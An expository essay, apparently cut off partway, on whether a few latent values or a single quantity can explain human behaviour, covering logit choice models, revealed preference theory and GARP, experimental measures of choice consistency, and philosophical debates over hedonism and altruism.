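# Can a few underlying values explain all human behaviour? Describing values and prescribing them

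## What a latent-value model claims

A latent-value model explains people's behaviour using quantities that nobody observes directly, such as a utility, a level of pleasure or the weight a person gives to security. Researchers infer these latent values from choices or from answers to questions, then use them to explain or predict further choices. Economics, psychology, neuroscience and philosophy all have models of this kind, and the most ambitious reduce all behaviour to one quantity or a handful. People often confuse explaining behaviour in this way with working out what a person ought to value.

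To see how a latent-value model works, suppose Ana has job offers from a bank and a clinic, and three things matter to her: pay, free time and how useful the work is. Each job gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of the three, and Ana gives each of the three a weight.

| | Pay | Free time | Usefulness | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Bank | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Clinic | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |

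The last column is the weighted sum V = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3, where the x's are a job's scores and the w's are the weights. For the bank that is 0.5×9 + 0.3×3 + 0.2×4 = 6.2, and for the clinic 0.5×5 + 0.3×6 + 0.2×8 = 5.9, so Ana takes the bank job. V is a simple utility function, meaning a rule that gives each option a number so that the chosen option has the highest one.

### Adding noise

As it stands the model is too sure of itself. The bank wins by 0.3, and the rule sends Ana there every time, exactly as it would if the bank won by 3. Real people waver over close calls. The economist McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the usual remedy to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people draw a scale of values at random on each occasion and then pick whatever comes out highest on it. In symbols, the utility that decides is U = V + ε, where ε is a random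 term, drawn separately for each option. If these terms are independent and all follow one particular distribution (McFadden calls it Weibull, while textbooks now tend to say "type I extreme value"), the chance of each choice takes a form known as the logit:

P(bank) = e^(μ·V(bank)) / [e^(μ·V(bank)) + e^(μ·V(clinic))]

The scale parameter μ rises as the noise shrinks. With μ = 1, e^6.2 is about 492.7 and e^5.9 about 365.0, so the bank's chance of being chosen is 492.7/857.7, or 57%. With μ = 5, it is 82%. As μ falls towards zero, the chance approaches 50% whatever the weights are.

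That 57% can mean two things. Ana might pick the bank 57 times if she faced the same choice 100 times. Or 100 people might share the same V for each job but have different settled tastes that the researcher cannot see, with 57 of them preferring the bank. McFadden points out that the two interpretations are formally equivalent, and he considers this an advantage because the second fits the classical picture of a rational consumer. It also means that a good fit to many people's one-off choices doesn't establish whether any of them would choose differently if they faced the same choice again.

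The logit rule also assumes that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Suppose a second bank makes Ana an offer identical to the first except for the bank's name. With μ = 1, the rule lowers the clinic's chance from 43% to 27%. That seems wrong, because one would expect Ana to decide between banking and the clinic much as before and then pick a bank at random. McFadden, who credits the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles of different colours. More flexible choice rules avoid the problem, though they are harder to compute. A failed prediction may therefore be evidence against the choice rule rather than the weights.

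### What choices reveal about the weights

An observer can read Ana's pay and hours off the contracts. Usefulness is less clear-cut, since its score is already somebody's judgement. The weights, V and the noise are all latent, and an observer can learn very little about them from one choice. If we ignore the noise, Ana's choice of the bank job shows only that 4·w1 is greater than 3·w2 + 4·w3. Her weights satisfy that, but so do 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the weights of someone who cares about almost nothing except money. Narrowing the range of possible weights takes many choices among jobs that differ in different ways.

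Some uncertainty about the weights remains however many choices we observe. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that choices identify only the product of μ and each weight. Ana, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and μ = 5, behaves exactly like someone with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1 and μ = 1, so her choices can't tell us whether she cares more about everything or wavers less. They can reveal the ratios between her weights. For Ana, a point of pay is worth 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, points of free time.

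Economists estimate ratios like this for real jobs. For *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in a 2015 survey, asking workers to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs based on their own current wages and conditions. They validated the answers with actual job choices. According to the University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise*, workers valued ten days of paid time off as much as a 16.4% wage increase, and setting their own schedule as much as an 8.9% increase. These figures are in effect the weights on time off and on control of one's hours, divided by the weight on pay. Dividing cancels the unknown μ, which makes the ratios meaningful even though the raw weights are not.

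### Three ways to read the weights

Even if the fitted weights predict Ana's choices well, it is unclear what the researcher has learned about her. People have proposed at least three answers.

On one reading, the weights only summarise the pattern in Ana's choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism and note that it survives in economics long after psychology gave it up. It is appealing because choices are most of the evidence economists have, and if preferences are just patterns of choice, economists don't have to make a risky inference from behaviour to the mind. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two standard objections. The first is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Ana turns down the clinic because she wrongly thinks it requires weekend work, a researcher who knows only her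 choice will attribute it to a low weight on usefulness, and will mispredict her once somebody corrects her. The second is that if "Ana prefers the bank" just means that she picks the bank, then saying her preference caused the choice explains nothing.

On the rival reading, the weights are something real inside Ana that helps to produce her choice. Dietrich and List defend this view and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists accept as real although they cannot observe them directly. Suppose that in one model Ana weighs three things, in another she copies whatever her older sister did, and both models predict the same choices. A strict behaviourist would treat them as the same theory, but for Dietrich and List they are rivals, and evidence from what Ana reports, or from her brain, could decide between them.

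There are doubts about this reading too. Beck discusses an argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma about somebody who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm before a meeting. To fit both choices into a consistent preference ordering, we have to treat "coffee on a quiet day" and "coffee before a meeting" as separate options, but ordinary desires do not seem that specific. Beck replies that the argument depends on a doubtful view of what kind of mental state a preference would have to be. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, takes a position in between, treating preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and could have many different underlying mechanisms. The most radical doubt comes from Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), who in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* call it a "Platonic myth" that a person's utilities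 exist deep down, waiting for an analyst to uncover them. In their account, people build utilities gradually by answering simple hypothetical questions, noticing that the answers conflict and revising them. If they are right, asking Ana for her weights partly creates them.

The shorthand reading may be enough to predict Ana's behaviour, as long as her beliefs and circumstances don't change. But the claim that values *explain* behaviour seems to require either the causal reading or something close to Guala's.

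On the third reading, the weights are a standard that Ana endorses. If she thinks on reflection that the right weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the clinic scores higher, 6.5 to 5.2, but she may still take the bank job while believing that the clinic is the better one. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives the classic account of such conflicts between motivation and judgement. In his example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash the racquet into the opponent's face, but doesn't think that doing so would be good at all. Watson therefore separates a person's motivational system, the considerations that move them to act, from their valuational system, which together with their beliefs yields judgements about what to do, all things considered. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good and defensible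 life.

Behaviour is still evidence about values in this sense. Watson grants that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, that would be evidence against their holding it. But the link is loose, and some philosophers tie values even less closely to behaviour. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values by what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and Ana may never have been in such conditions.

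### Four claims in one

"A few values explain all human behaviour" contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest.

A latent-value model implies, first, that all the options can be compared on a single scale. The weighted sum depends on this: at Ana's weights, 0.4 of a point of pay makes up for the loss of one point of usefulness, and enough pay makes up for anything. A person who would not work for an arms manufacturer at any salary has no such exchange rate. Others may be unable to rank two jobs and also unwilling to call them equal. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes models that allow for this. In one, an option counts as at least as good as another only if it does as well or better on most criteria and is not drastically worse on any. Suppose a gap of four points counts as drastically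 worse. The clinic wins on two of Ana's three criteria, but its pay is four points lower, and the bank wins on only one. Neither job counts as at least as good as the other, so there is no V to compute.

The claim that there are few values is separate from the claim that they combine on a single scale. Ana's model has three values and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten, but a single scale could combine three hundred. A person might also have only two values and no way of trading one for the other. A small number of values can make a model look simpler than it is, because ten values with separate weights for each of a thousand people require ten thousand fitted numbers.

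A model that explains deliberate choices may still not explain all behaviour. Ana, who has two contracts to choose between and a week to decide, is close to an ideal case for such a model. Bell and colleagues guess that a person makes perhaps a dozen serious, deliberate choices in a lifetime, and they call it "a terrible distortion" to describe how most careers turn out in terms of such choices. Much also depends on tradition, duty, default and luck. A model could predict Ana's decision exactly without explaining how she came to have those two offers, or why she checks her phone forty times a day.

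Finally, the values have to stay fixed across situations. The weights that explain why Ana went to the bank on Tuesday should also apply on Friday, when she chooses a flat, and when somebody words the question differently. Some drift is harmless. Cailloux and Destercke observe that one can treat random fluctuation as deviation from an underlying stable ordering, which ε represents in the logit model. They add that preferences also shift systematically with how the options are presented, and a purely random term does not cover that.

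These claims are in tension. When a model fails in a new situation, a researcher can nearly always rescue it by adding a quantity or letting the weights change there. Either repair improves coverage but makes the model less simple. A model with fresh weights for every occasion would fit whatever Ana does but could not predict it. The hard question is whether one model can make all four claims at once and still rule out any behaviour.

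### Describing and prescribing

So far V has been part of a model meant to describe how people behave, so their behaviour can directly show that the model is wrong. If it predicts a 57% chance of choosing the bank, but 800 out of 1,000 people in Ana's position choose the clinic, something in the model is wrong.

The same formula can also serve as a prescriptive framework, a principled account of what people should value or choose. People's failure to follow such a framework does not refute it, but it is open to objection if its principles contradict each other, if they have consequences that people reject after careful thought, or if nobody can use it. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a recruiter who models a company's past hiring and finds a bias against applicants from one social group. An accurate descriptive model would reproduce the bias, so the recruiter wants a model that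 contradicts the data.

Bell and colleagues divide the field into three kinds of analysis. Descriptive analysis studies how people actually decide, and they judge its models by empirical validity, meaning how well the models match observed choices. Normative analysis studies how an idealised, fully rational person would decide, and they judge its models by theoretical adequacy, meaning whether the idealisation is acceptable. Prescriptive analysis looks for ways to help real people, with their anxieties and limited attention, decide better, and they judge it by its pragmatic value. Their example is stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. People sometimes choose the dominated gamble. A normative theory is doubtful if it counts that choice as rational, a descriptive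 theory has to account for the choice, and a prescriptive analyst looks for a procedure that makes it rarer.

In prescriptive work as Bell and colleagues see it, an adviser might help Ana decide between the bank and the clinic by inventing a third job that she clearly prefers to the clinic but clearly likes less than the bank. If she also thinks that her preferences ought to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), she should prefer the bank to the clinic. Bell and colleagues warn that the adviser should also look for an invented job that leads to the opposite answer, because the adviser may have used the first one to talk Ana into a preference she does not have.

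The descriptive and normative aims are easy to confuse, and economists have a respectable reason for connecting them. They often use a model of ideally rational agents as a first approximation to real ones, arguing that if people strayed too far from it, others would profit from their mistakes until behaviour moved back. Bell and colleagues note that the model's normative appeal then supports its claim to describe real behaviour. The argument may hold for traders in a busy market, but it is harder to apply to Ana's choice of job, where it is unclear who would profit from her mistake.

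Authors use these terms differently, as Cailloux and Destercke warn, and Bell and colleagues offer their definitions for a single chapter only. From here on, "descriptive" has the sense Bell and colleagues give it. "Prescriptive" is broader than in their usage and covers any principled account of what people should value or choose, including much of what they call normative. Moving from a description of people's values to such an account requires a separate argument. "Normative" describes any assumption about what counts as good or rational. Such assumptions also occur in descriptive work. For example, a researcher who records Ana's choice of the bank as a mistake has made one.

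## When a utility function can be fitted to behaviour

Ana's weighted sum assumed a list of things she values and a rule for combining them. Economists have a test that assumes neither. They look for any utility function under which everything a person chose was the best option available. Such a function *rationalises* the choices. If none exists, no fixed set of values on a common scale fits the person's behaviour exactly, however many values the set contains.

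The economist Paul Samuelson started this line of work, known as revealed preference theory, in 1938. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) describes it as an inverse problem. The economist starts from a finite list of prices and purchases and tries to work out whether any utility function could have produced those purchases, and what it might look like, rather than starting from a utility function and deriving what somebody will buy.

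### From purchases to preferences

Shopping suits this approach because prices show what else the shopper could have bought. Suppose Ben has a budget for apples and pears. If he buys one basket when another would have cost no more, he reveals that he likes his own at least as much. If the other would have cost less, and he always prefers more fruit, he reveals that he likes his own more, because he could have bought the other basket plus extra fruit.

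Without that proviso, any purchases would pass the test, because a utility function that gives every basket the same number would make every basket a best one.

Let x_i be the basket Ben buys on occasion i and p_i the prices he faces. Any other basket x_j would have cost him p_i·x_j, the sum of each quantity times its price. Economists call x_i "directly revealed preferred" to x_j if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i, and strictly so if x_j would have cost less. If Ben reveals that he likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then he has indirectly revealed that he likes A at least as much as C.

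The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that the comparisons never contradict each other:

*If x_i is revealed preferred to x_j, directly or through a chain, then x_j is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_i.*

So if Ben's purchases show that he likes A at least as much as B, he must never have bought B when A was cheaper. The name comes from Hal Varian's work of 1982. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, note that Sydney Afriat had introduced an equivalent condition in 1967 and called it "cyclical consistency". Afriat's name is more descriptive, because every violation is a cycle: A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is strictly better than A. No utility function can reproduce such a cycle, because it would have to give A a number higher than itself.

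Cycles therefore rule out a utility function, and Afriat's theorem adds the less obvious converse that only cycles do. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with the quantity of every good rationalises it.

The theorem also provides a way to build the function. Each purchase gets a utility level U_i and a positive multiplier λ_i, and for every pair of purchases these numbers have to satisfy

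U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j·p_j·(x_i − x_j).

A computer can quickly find such numbers or show that none exist. If they exist, one utility function that fits the purchases gives each basket x the smallest value of U_j + λ_j·p_j·(x − x_j) over all purchases j.

### Two visits that contradict each other

Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1 on Monday, and Ben buys 4 apples and 1 pear. On Friday the prices have swapped, and he buys 1 apple and 4 pears.

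| | Cost on Monday | Cost on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Apple basket (4 apples, 1 pear) | 9, Ben buys it | 6 |
| Pear basket (1 apple, 4 pears) | 6 | 9, Ben buys it |

Each time, Ben pays 9 for his basket when the other would have cost 6, so he reveals a strict preference for the apple basket on Monday and for the pear basket on Friday. These purchases violate GARP, so no utility function that rises with both fruits can rationalise them. Afriat's inequalities therefore have no solution. They require U_apple ≤ U_pear − 3λ_Friday and U_pear ≤ U_apple − 3λ_Monday. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_Monday + λ_Friday), which is impossible because both multipliers are positive.

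Ben's mistake, if it is one, is to buy more of whichever fruit is more expensive. Suppose he had instead bought 1 apple and 7 pears on Monday, and 7 apples and 1 pear on Friday. Each day, the basket he bought would again have cost 9, but the other would have cost 15, which he could not have afforded. His choices would therefore not show which basket he prefers, so they would not contradict each other. One utility function that rationalises these purchases is the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of pears. On Monday, a basket costs 2a + b, so no basket within Ben's budget of 9 has a utility above 9, and the one he buys has a utility of exactly 9. The same holds on Friday with the fruits reversed.

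### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A single inconsistent choice in two years of shopping is enough to violate GARP, so researchers need a measure of how serious the violations are. The most common is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. It uses a fraction e between 0 and 1, and counts a comparison only when the other basket would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the other basket would have saved the shopper little. The index is the largest e at which no violations remain.

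For Ben, a comparison counts only if 6 ≤ 9e, that is, if e is at least 2/3. At any higher e, Ben's choices imply that each basket is strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction. At exactly 2/3, they imply only that the baskets are tied, which is consistent. Ben's index is therefore 2/3.

Suppose Ben has a utility function. Then one of the two baskets must be at least as good as the other. If it is the pear basket, he paid 9 on Monday when he could have done at least as well for 6. If it is the apple basket, he made the same mistake on Friday. Either way, he wasted at least a third of his money on one of the visits. Polisson and Quah show that the index can be read this way in general. If it is 0.9, there is a utility function under which the shopper never overspends by materially more than 10%, but none under which his worst overspending is materially less than that.

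The index doesn't measure how shrewdly somebody shops. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a consumer buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs 1, and two units of each when each costs 2. Buying the large basket at the low prices and the small one at the high prices would have cost 8 in total instead of 10. Yet the purchases satisfy GARP and score a perfect 1. Polisson and Quah think this is right, since the second purchase might be for a festival, when people want more food even if it costs more.

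Another score is the Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. For Ben it is one half, because dropping either visit removes the contradiction. The index gives a slip that costs a penny the same weight as one that costs a third of the budget, and He and Hu note that computing it exactly is hard for long lists of choices. The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from somebody by exploiting the contradictions. A trader who bought each of Ben's baskets on the day it cost 6 and sold it to him on the day he paid 9 would make 6 of the 18 Ben spent.

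### How consistent people are

In a typical laboratory version of the test, people divide a budget many times at different prices. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer split 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times, choosing from 11 possible splits each time. A token was worth a different amount of cash in each account, and the exchange rates changed each round. Only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. Putting every token into the account with the better rate gives the highest average payment, but spreading them across both reduces the risk.

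The average efficiency index was 0.941, and 28.2% of the participants made no inconsistent choices. To check that the test could detect inconsistency, Chen and colleagues simulated participants who picked their splits at random. Only 1.5% of these scored above 0.9. Real participants were much more consistent, and earlier experiments on risky choices produced similar averages, from 0.881 to 0.979.

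Perfect consistency seems to be rarer when the task is harder. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in only one of three possible states. The participants knew that one state had a one-in-three chance of occurring, but not how likely each of the other two was. Only 20 of them (13%) satisfied GARP exactly.

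Most came fairly close, but how close depended on the restrictions placed on the utility function. Dembo and colleagues first required it to respect stochastic dominance, given the odds the participants knew, and to treat the two states with unknown odds alike, and 68.2% of participants scored above 0.9. When the function also had to treat all three states as equally likely, the share fell to 44.8%. It fell to 28.6% when the function also had to be an expected utility, which is the sum of each possible payoff's utility multiplied by its probability, and nobody fitted perfectly. The claim that people maximise some utility function was therefore much better supported here than the claim that they maximise a particular kind. Dembo and colleagues also found that different models suited different people, and they caution against adopting any one model as a universal description.

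### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If consistency reflects a general ability to choose in line with one's own values, people who are consistent in the laboratory should also be consistent elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this with their participants' shopping records. For each of 24 consecutive months, they added up each person's purchases of meat and of vegetables and worked out the average price that person faced for each. They then treated each month as one choice between the two goods.

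The average score was 0.946, almost the same as in the laboratory. But the two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices that Chen and colleagues tried. Someone's consistency with the tokens was essentially no help in predicting their consistency with the groceries.

The type of decision explains at most part of this. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made 22 choices in each of three tasks. These were the token task, a social task in which they divided money between themselves and another participant, and a food task in which they divided a grocery budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlation between scores was 0.41 for the token and social tasks, 0.31 for token and food, and 0.25 for social and food. Correlations within the supermarket scores were weaker, ranging from −0.05 to 0.17 between food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between years.

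Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one, much as psychologists came to think of intelligence. They may be right, but the supermarket scores may instead be too noisy a measure of any lasting trait to correlate with anything, since a person's score in one period barely predicts their score in another. Chen and colleagues did find that the correlations within the supermarket data rose when they made stronger assumptions about what shoppers' preferences look like.

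The supermarket scores may also be weak evidence of maximising. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's actual divisions of spending among that person's budgets 10,000 times. They counted somebody as an approximate utility maximiser only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. In the token task 77% of people passed, but for the supermarket purchases only 23% did, despite the average score of 0.946. A likely reason is that many households spend a similar share on meat every month, so reordering the months makes little difference. Someone can score highly by shopping in much the same way whatever the prices are.

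### A test that weakens as goods are added

Even random choices often satisfy GARP. Suppose Ben splits his 9 at random on each visit, with every split equally likely. He contradicts himself only if he buys more than 3 apples on Monday and more than 3 pears on Friday. Each has a one in three chance of happening, so he has a one in nine chance of contradicting himself and otherwise looks perfectly rational.

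Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that having more goods makes consistency easier. They measure the share of all possible spending patterns that satisfy GARP, an approach that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten. In their illustration with two budgets and two goods, the share is 40/49, or about 82%. With a third good it rises to about 95%. For any fixed number of choices, the share that fails GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying across goods.

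This happens because a cycle needs an unlikely kind of basket. Every cycle includes a dearer occasion, when prices were higher on average relative to the budget, on which the shopper could still have afforded the basket bought on a cheaper one. That can only happen if the basket leans heavily towards goods whose prices did not rise much. Plenty of baskets do when there are only two goods, but with twenty, nearly all the possible ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly over many goods, so the cost of the basket follows the average price and the shopper can't afford it on the dearer occasion. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing many coins, where results close to half heads far outnumber results that are nearly all heads.

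Random choices usually pass the test with far fewer goods than the thousands an ordinary supermarket sells. Crawford and Tian simulated random choices with price variation that matched the grocery records of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With 10 choices, more than 90% of random behaviour passed once there were 9 goods. Collecting more data helped only a little. With 50 choices, 95% still passed once there were 20 goods.

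Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming more. One common assumption is separability, which means that goods fall into groups and that a person's preferences within a group do not depend on what they buy outside it. With 24 goods and 10 choices, nearly all random behaviour passes the basic test. If the goods form three groups of eight, at most 73% passes, and if they form six groups of four, at most 7% does. Choosing the budgets well also makes the test stricter, but random behaviour still passes too often.

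Chen and colleagues' supermarket test depends on such an assumption. They reduce a household's shopping to two goods, meat and vegetables, which keeps the test hard to pass but requires them to assume that preferences over these goods are separable from everything else the household buys. A family that buys more meat when relatives visit could therefore fail the test without making a mistake. A failure shows only that the utility function and the assumptions needed to test it cannot all be right, and with weaker assumptions the test rejects less.

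### Letting utility depend on anything

The fruit example produced a contradiction because Ben's utility could depend only on how many apples and pears he had. If it can also depend on the day, he might like apples on Mondays and pears on Fridays. "Apples on Monday" and "apples on Friday" are then different goods, so his choices on the two visits no longer contradict each other. The same reasoning made the choices of the person who drinks coffee one day and tea before the next day's meeting consistent. Distinguishing goods in this way is often reasonable, since people do want different things on different days, but the mathematics doesn't limit how finely we can distinguish them.

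A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the person did at each moment and 0 to everything else they could have done. The person then maximised utility at every moment of their life. If Ben sneezed at a quarter past three, he counts as having preferred sneezing to everything else he could have done then.

A version of this construction appears in a comment on the online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. The essay grants that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but questions whether such a model is useful. The commenter replied that the function need not be complex. Given any model that predicts what a person will do, one can assign a utility of 1 to the predicted act and 0 to all others, then select the act with the highest utility. The resulting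 utility-maximising model is barely more complicated than the original.

Critics call this the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the marksman who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. The utilities can't help to predict an act because they are assigned only once the act is known. A function could have been fitted just as well if the person had done the opposite, and one can even be fitted to a rock by assigning a utility of 1 to lying still and 0 to moving. The commenter's version does make predictions, but all of them come from the model inside it. The commenter replied that a common format lets researchers compare very different agents and apply general theorems to them. That is a reason to use utility as a notation, but it isn't evidence that people have stable values.

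*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of a philosophical book, discusses the same problem in ordinary language. It considers someone who pursues a goal that seems to frustrate all their other goals. A defender of utility maximisation can answer that this goal must have outweighed the others, so the person was promoting their ends after all. The chapter objects that this makes the requirement to promote one's ends vacuous, because we can always redescribe a person's priorities afterwards to fit whatever they did.

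So it is trivially true that all human behaviour maximises some utility function, but this doesn't make every particular utility function trivial. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, another online essay, develops this point in reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had used the 1-and-0 construction to argue that maximising a utility function does not show that a system has goals. The essay accepts the construction, but proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats the system as a maximiser. For example, a program that prints "twitch" over and over perfectly predicts a robot that only twitches. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the one with a utility of 1 makes the same predictions but is much longer, so the utility function contributes nothing.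 With a chess program, however, most people would predict the next move better by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

The idea gives plausible answers when applied to people. If Ana turned down hundreds of jobs and accepted a few, three weights might predict her decisions and be far shorter than a list of them. The rule "she picks it up when it buzzes" may describe her habit of checking her phone more briefly than any account that mentions her values. Description length puts a number on how brief each account is, so that they can be compared properly.

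Readers of the essay pointed out two weaknesses in this reply. The easiest way to predict something depends on who is predicting. Many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by supposing that it is pursuing some goal, which reflects their knowledge more than it reflects the laptop. The length of the shortest program is less subjective, since changing the programming language alters it by at most a fixed amount. But checking whether a utility function gives the shortest account requires already knowing a lot about the behaviour, so the criterion is little help in deciding in advance whether somebody has goals. It works better for judging a proposed utility function than for finding one. It still explains what is wrong with the sharpshooter's function without ruling out utility functions altogether.

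### What a pass leaves open

If somebody's choices satisfy GARP, and the test was demanding enough that random choices would probably have failed, we learn that their choices fit a single ordering of the options. This rules out a good deal of conceivable behaviour, but it falls far short of showing that a few values explain what the person does.

Fitting a utility function to someone's purchases leaves their preference ordering largely unknown. The consistent version of Ben bought 1 apple and 7 pears on Monday and 7 apples and 1 pear on Friday. If a is the number of apples and b the number of pears, the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b rationalises his purchases and ranks the two baskets equally. The smaller of 2a + b + 1 and a + 2b also rationalises them, but ranks Monday's basket higher. Adding the 1 to the other term instead ranks Friday's basket higher. We therefore cannot tell from his purchases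 which of the two baskets he prefers, or whether he cares about taste, health or his grandmother's orchard.

Passing the test also does not show that the ordering is simple. Afriat's construction uses two numbers for every choice, a level and a multiplier, so it could take 44 numbers to account for one participant's 22 choices in the token experiment. Recording the choices themselves would take only 22 numbers, each from 1 to 11. A much simpler function may also fit, but the theorem does not guarantee that one does.

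The cause of the choices is also open, as it was when Ana might have been copying her older sister. Suppose Ben never thinks about what he likes and always spends half his money on each fruit. His purchases will satisfy GARP at any prices, because somebody trying to make a × b as large as possible would buy the same amounts. Real people may well do something similar. Chen and colleagues cite work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others in which people whose choices were consistent with maximising utility often relied on simple rules that mimic it. The time people take to decide could help to separate the explanations. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes one theory that uses decision times, decision field theory, in which attention moves back and forth between possible consequences until support for one action reaches a threshold. Unlike a utility function alone,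 this theory makes predictions about hesitation as well as choice.

Finally, an ordering that fits a person's choices need not be a guide to what is good for them. Economists increasingly use consistency scores to measure the quality of people's decisions, and some have linked the scores to differences in wealth. This use makes the normative assumption that more consistent decisions are better ones. The economist Amartya Sen attacked a broader version of this assumption in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually do. He thought that somebody whose choices never conflict may be rational in a limited sense, but "must be a bit of a fool"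 if they have no use for the distinctions between these things. A smoker who responds to the price of cigarettes with perfect consistency gets an efficiency index of 1, whether they are content to smoke or desperate to stop.

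## Theories that trace all behaviour to one quantity

When researchers fit a utility function to someone's choices, they learn how the person ranked the options but not what the function's numbers measure. According to some theories, the numbers measure pleasure, which people always pursue, or the errors in people's predictions, which they always try to reduce. Researchers could in principle measure either one without looking at the choices, so evidence can count against these theories, as long as their defenders don't redefine pleasure or error whenever a case doesn't fit.

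### Pleasure as the only ultimate aim

Psychological hedonism is the thesis that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. It is one form of psychological egoism, the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Both views describe human motives without recommending them. Arguing from what people desire to what is desirable, as John Stuart Mill did, is a further step.

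The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Somebody who wants an espresso, and believes that the best one is on Main Street, will want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental, because the person has it only as a means to the coffee. An ultimate desire is for something wanted for its own sake. Hedonists accept that people want coffee, give to charity and care for their children, but hold that people's only ultimate desires concern their own feelings. La Rochefoucauld thought that even the most disinterested love "is, after all, but a kind of bargain", and Batson (2009) quotes him in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* as a spokesman for the orthodox Western view.

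Even heroic sacrifice does not easily refute this. Batson and Shaw (1991) discuss people who died so that others could live, including one who gave up a place in a rescue craft. An egoist can answer that they wanted to escape the guilt of letting others die, hoped for praise or a reward in the afterlife, or never expected to be killed. Any of these might be true of a particular hero. But if the egoist proposes a new hidden pleasure whenever the last one fails, "pleasure" explains no more than the utility of 1 that can be assigned to whatever a person did.

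### Butler, and Sober and Wilson

The bishop Joseph Butler made the classic objection to the view that people want only pleasure in 1726. We usually get pleasure from something because we already wanted it. A meal pleases a hungry person, and a victory pleases somebody who wanted to win. Butler thought that people who wanted only pleasure would find very little to give them any, so people must want other things too.

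The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reject this argument in *Unto Others* (1998), although they agree that hedonism is false. Butler may be right that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, but that does not explain where the desire came from. A person might want food because they want pleasure and believe that eating will provide it. The desire for food is then real but instrumental, as hedonists claim.

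Butler also pointed to revenge. Vengeful people want somebody else to suffer, and sometimes ruin themselves to bring it about, which looks neither self-interested nor kind. A hedonist can reply that they seek the satisfaction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* treats it as a harder question whether anybody ever desires another's harm for its own sake. Still, the example shows that egoism could be false without altruism being true. The desires to do one's duty and to see great art preserved show the same thing, if people ever have them as ultimate desires.

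Sober and Wilson's own case against hedonism is evolutionary. Natural selection favours parents who help a child in danger. A purely hedonistic parent helps only after noticing the danger, feeling distress at it, and believing that helping will relieve the distress. A parent who also has an ultimate desire for the child's welfare has a second route to the same behaviour. If each route works 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time, so selection should favour parents with both.

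This makes ultimate desires for other people's welfare plausible, but it doesn't prove they exist. Both routes depend on noticing the danger, so they may often fail together. Pain alone reliably makes people pull their hands out of a fire, so if evolution also made a child's cry almost impossible to bear, the second route would add little.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question in the laboratory. His hypothesis, called the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards somebody in need, produces an ultimate desire to help that person. Hedonists can accept that empathy leads to helping and still say that people help in order to relieve their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer.

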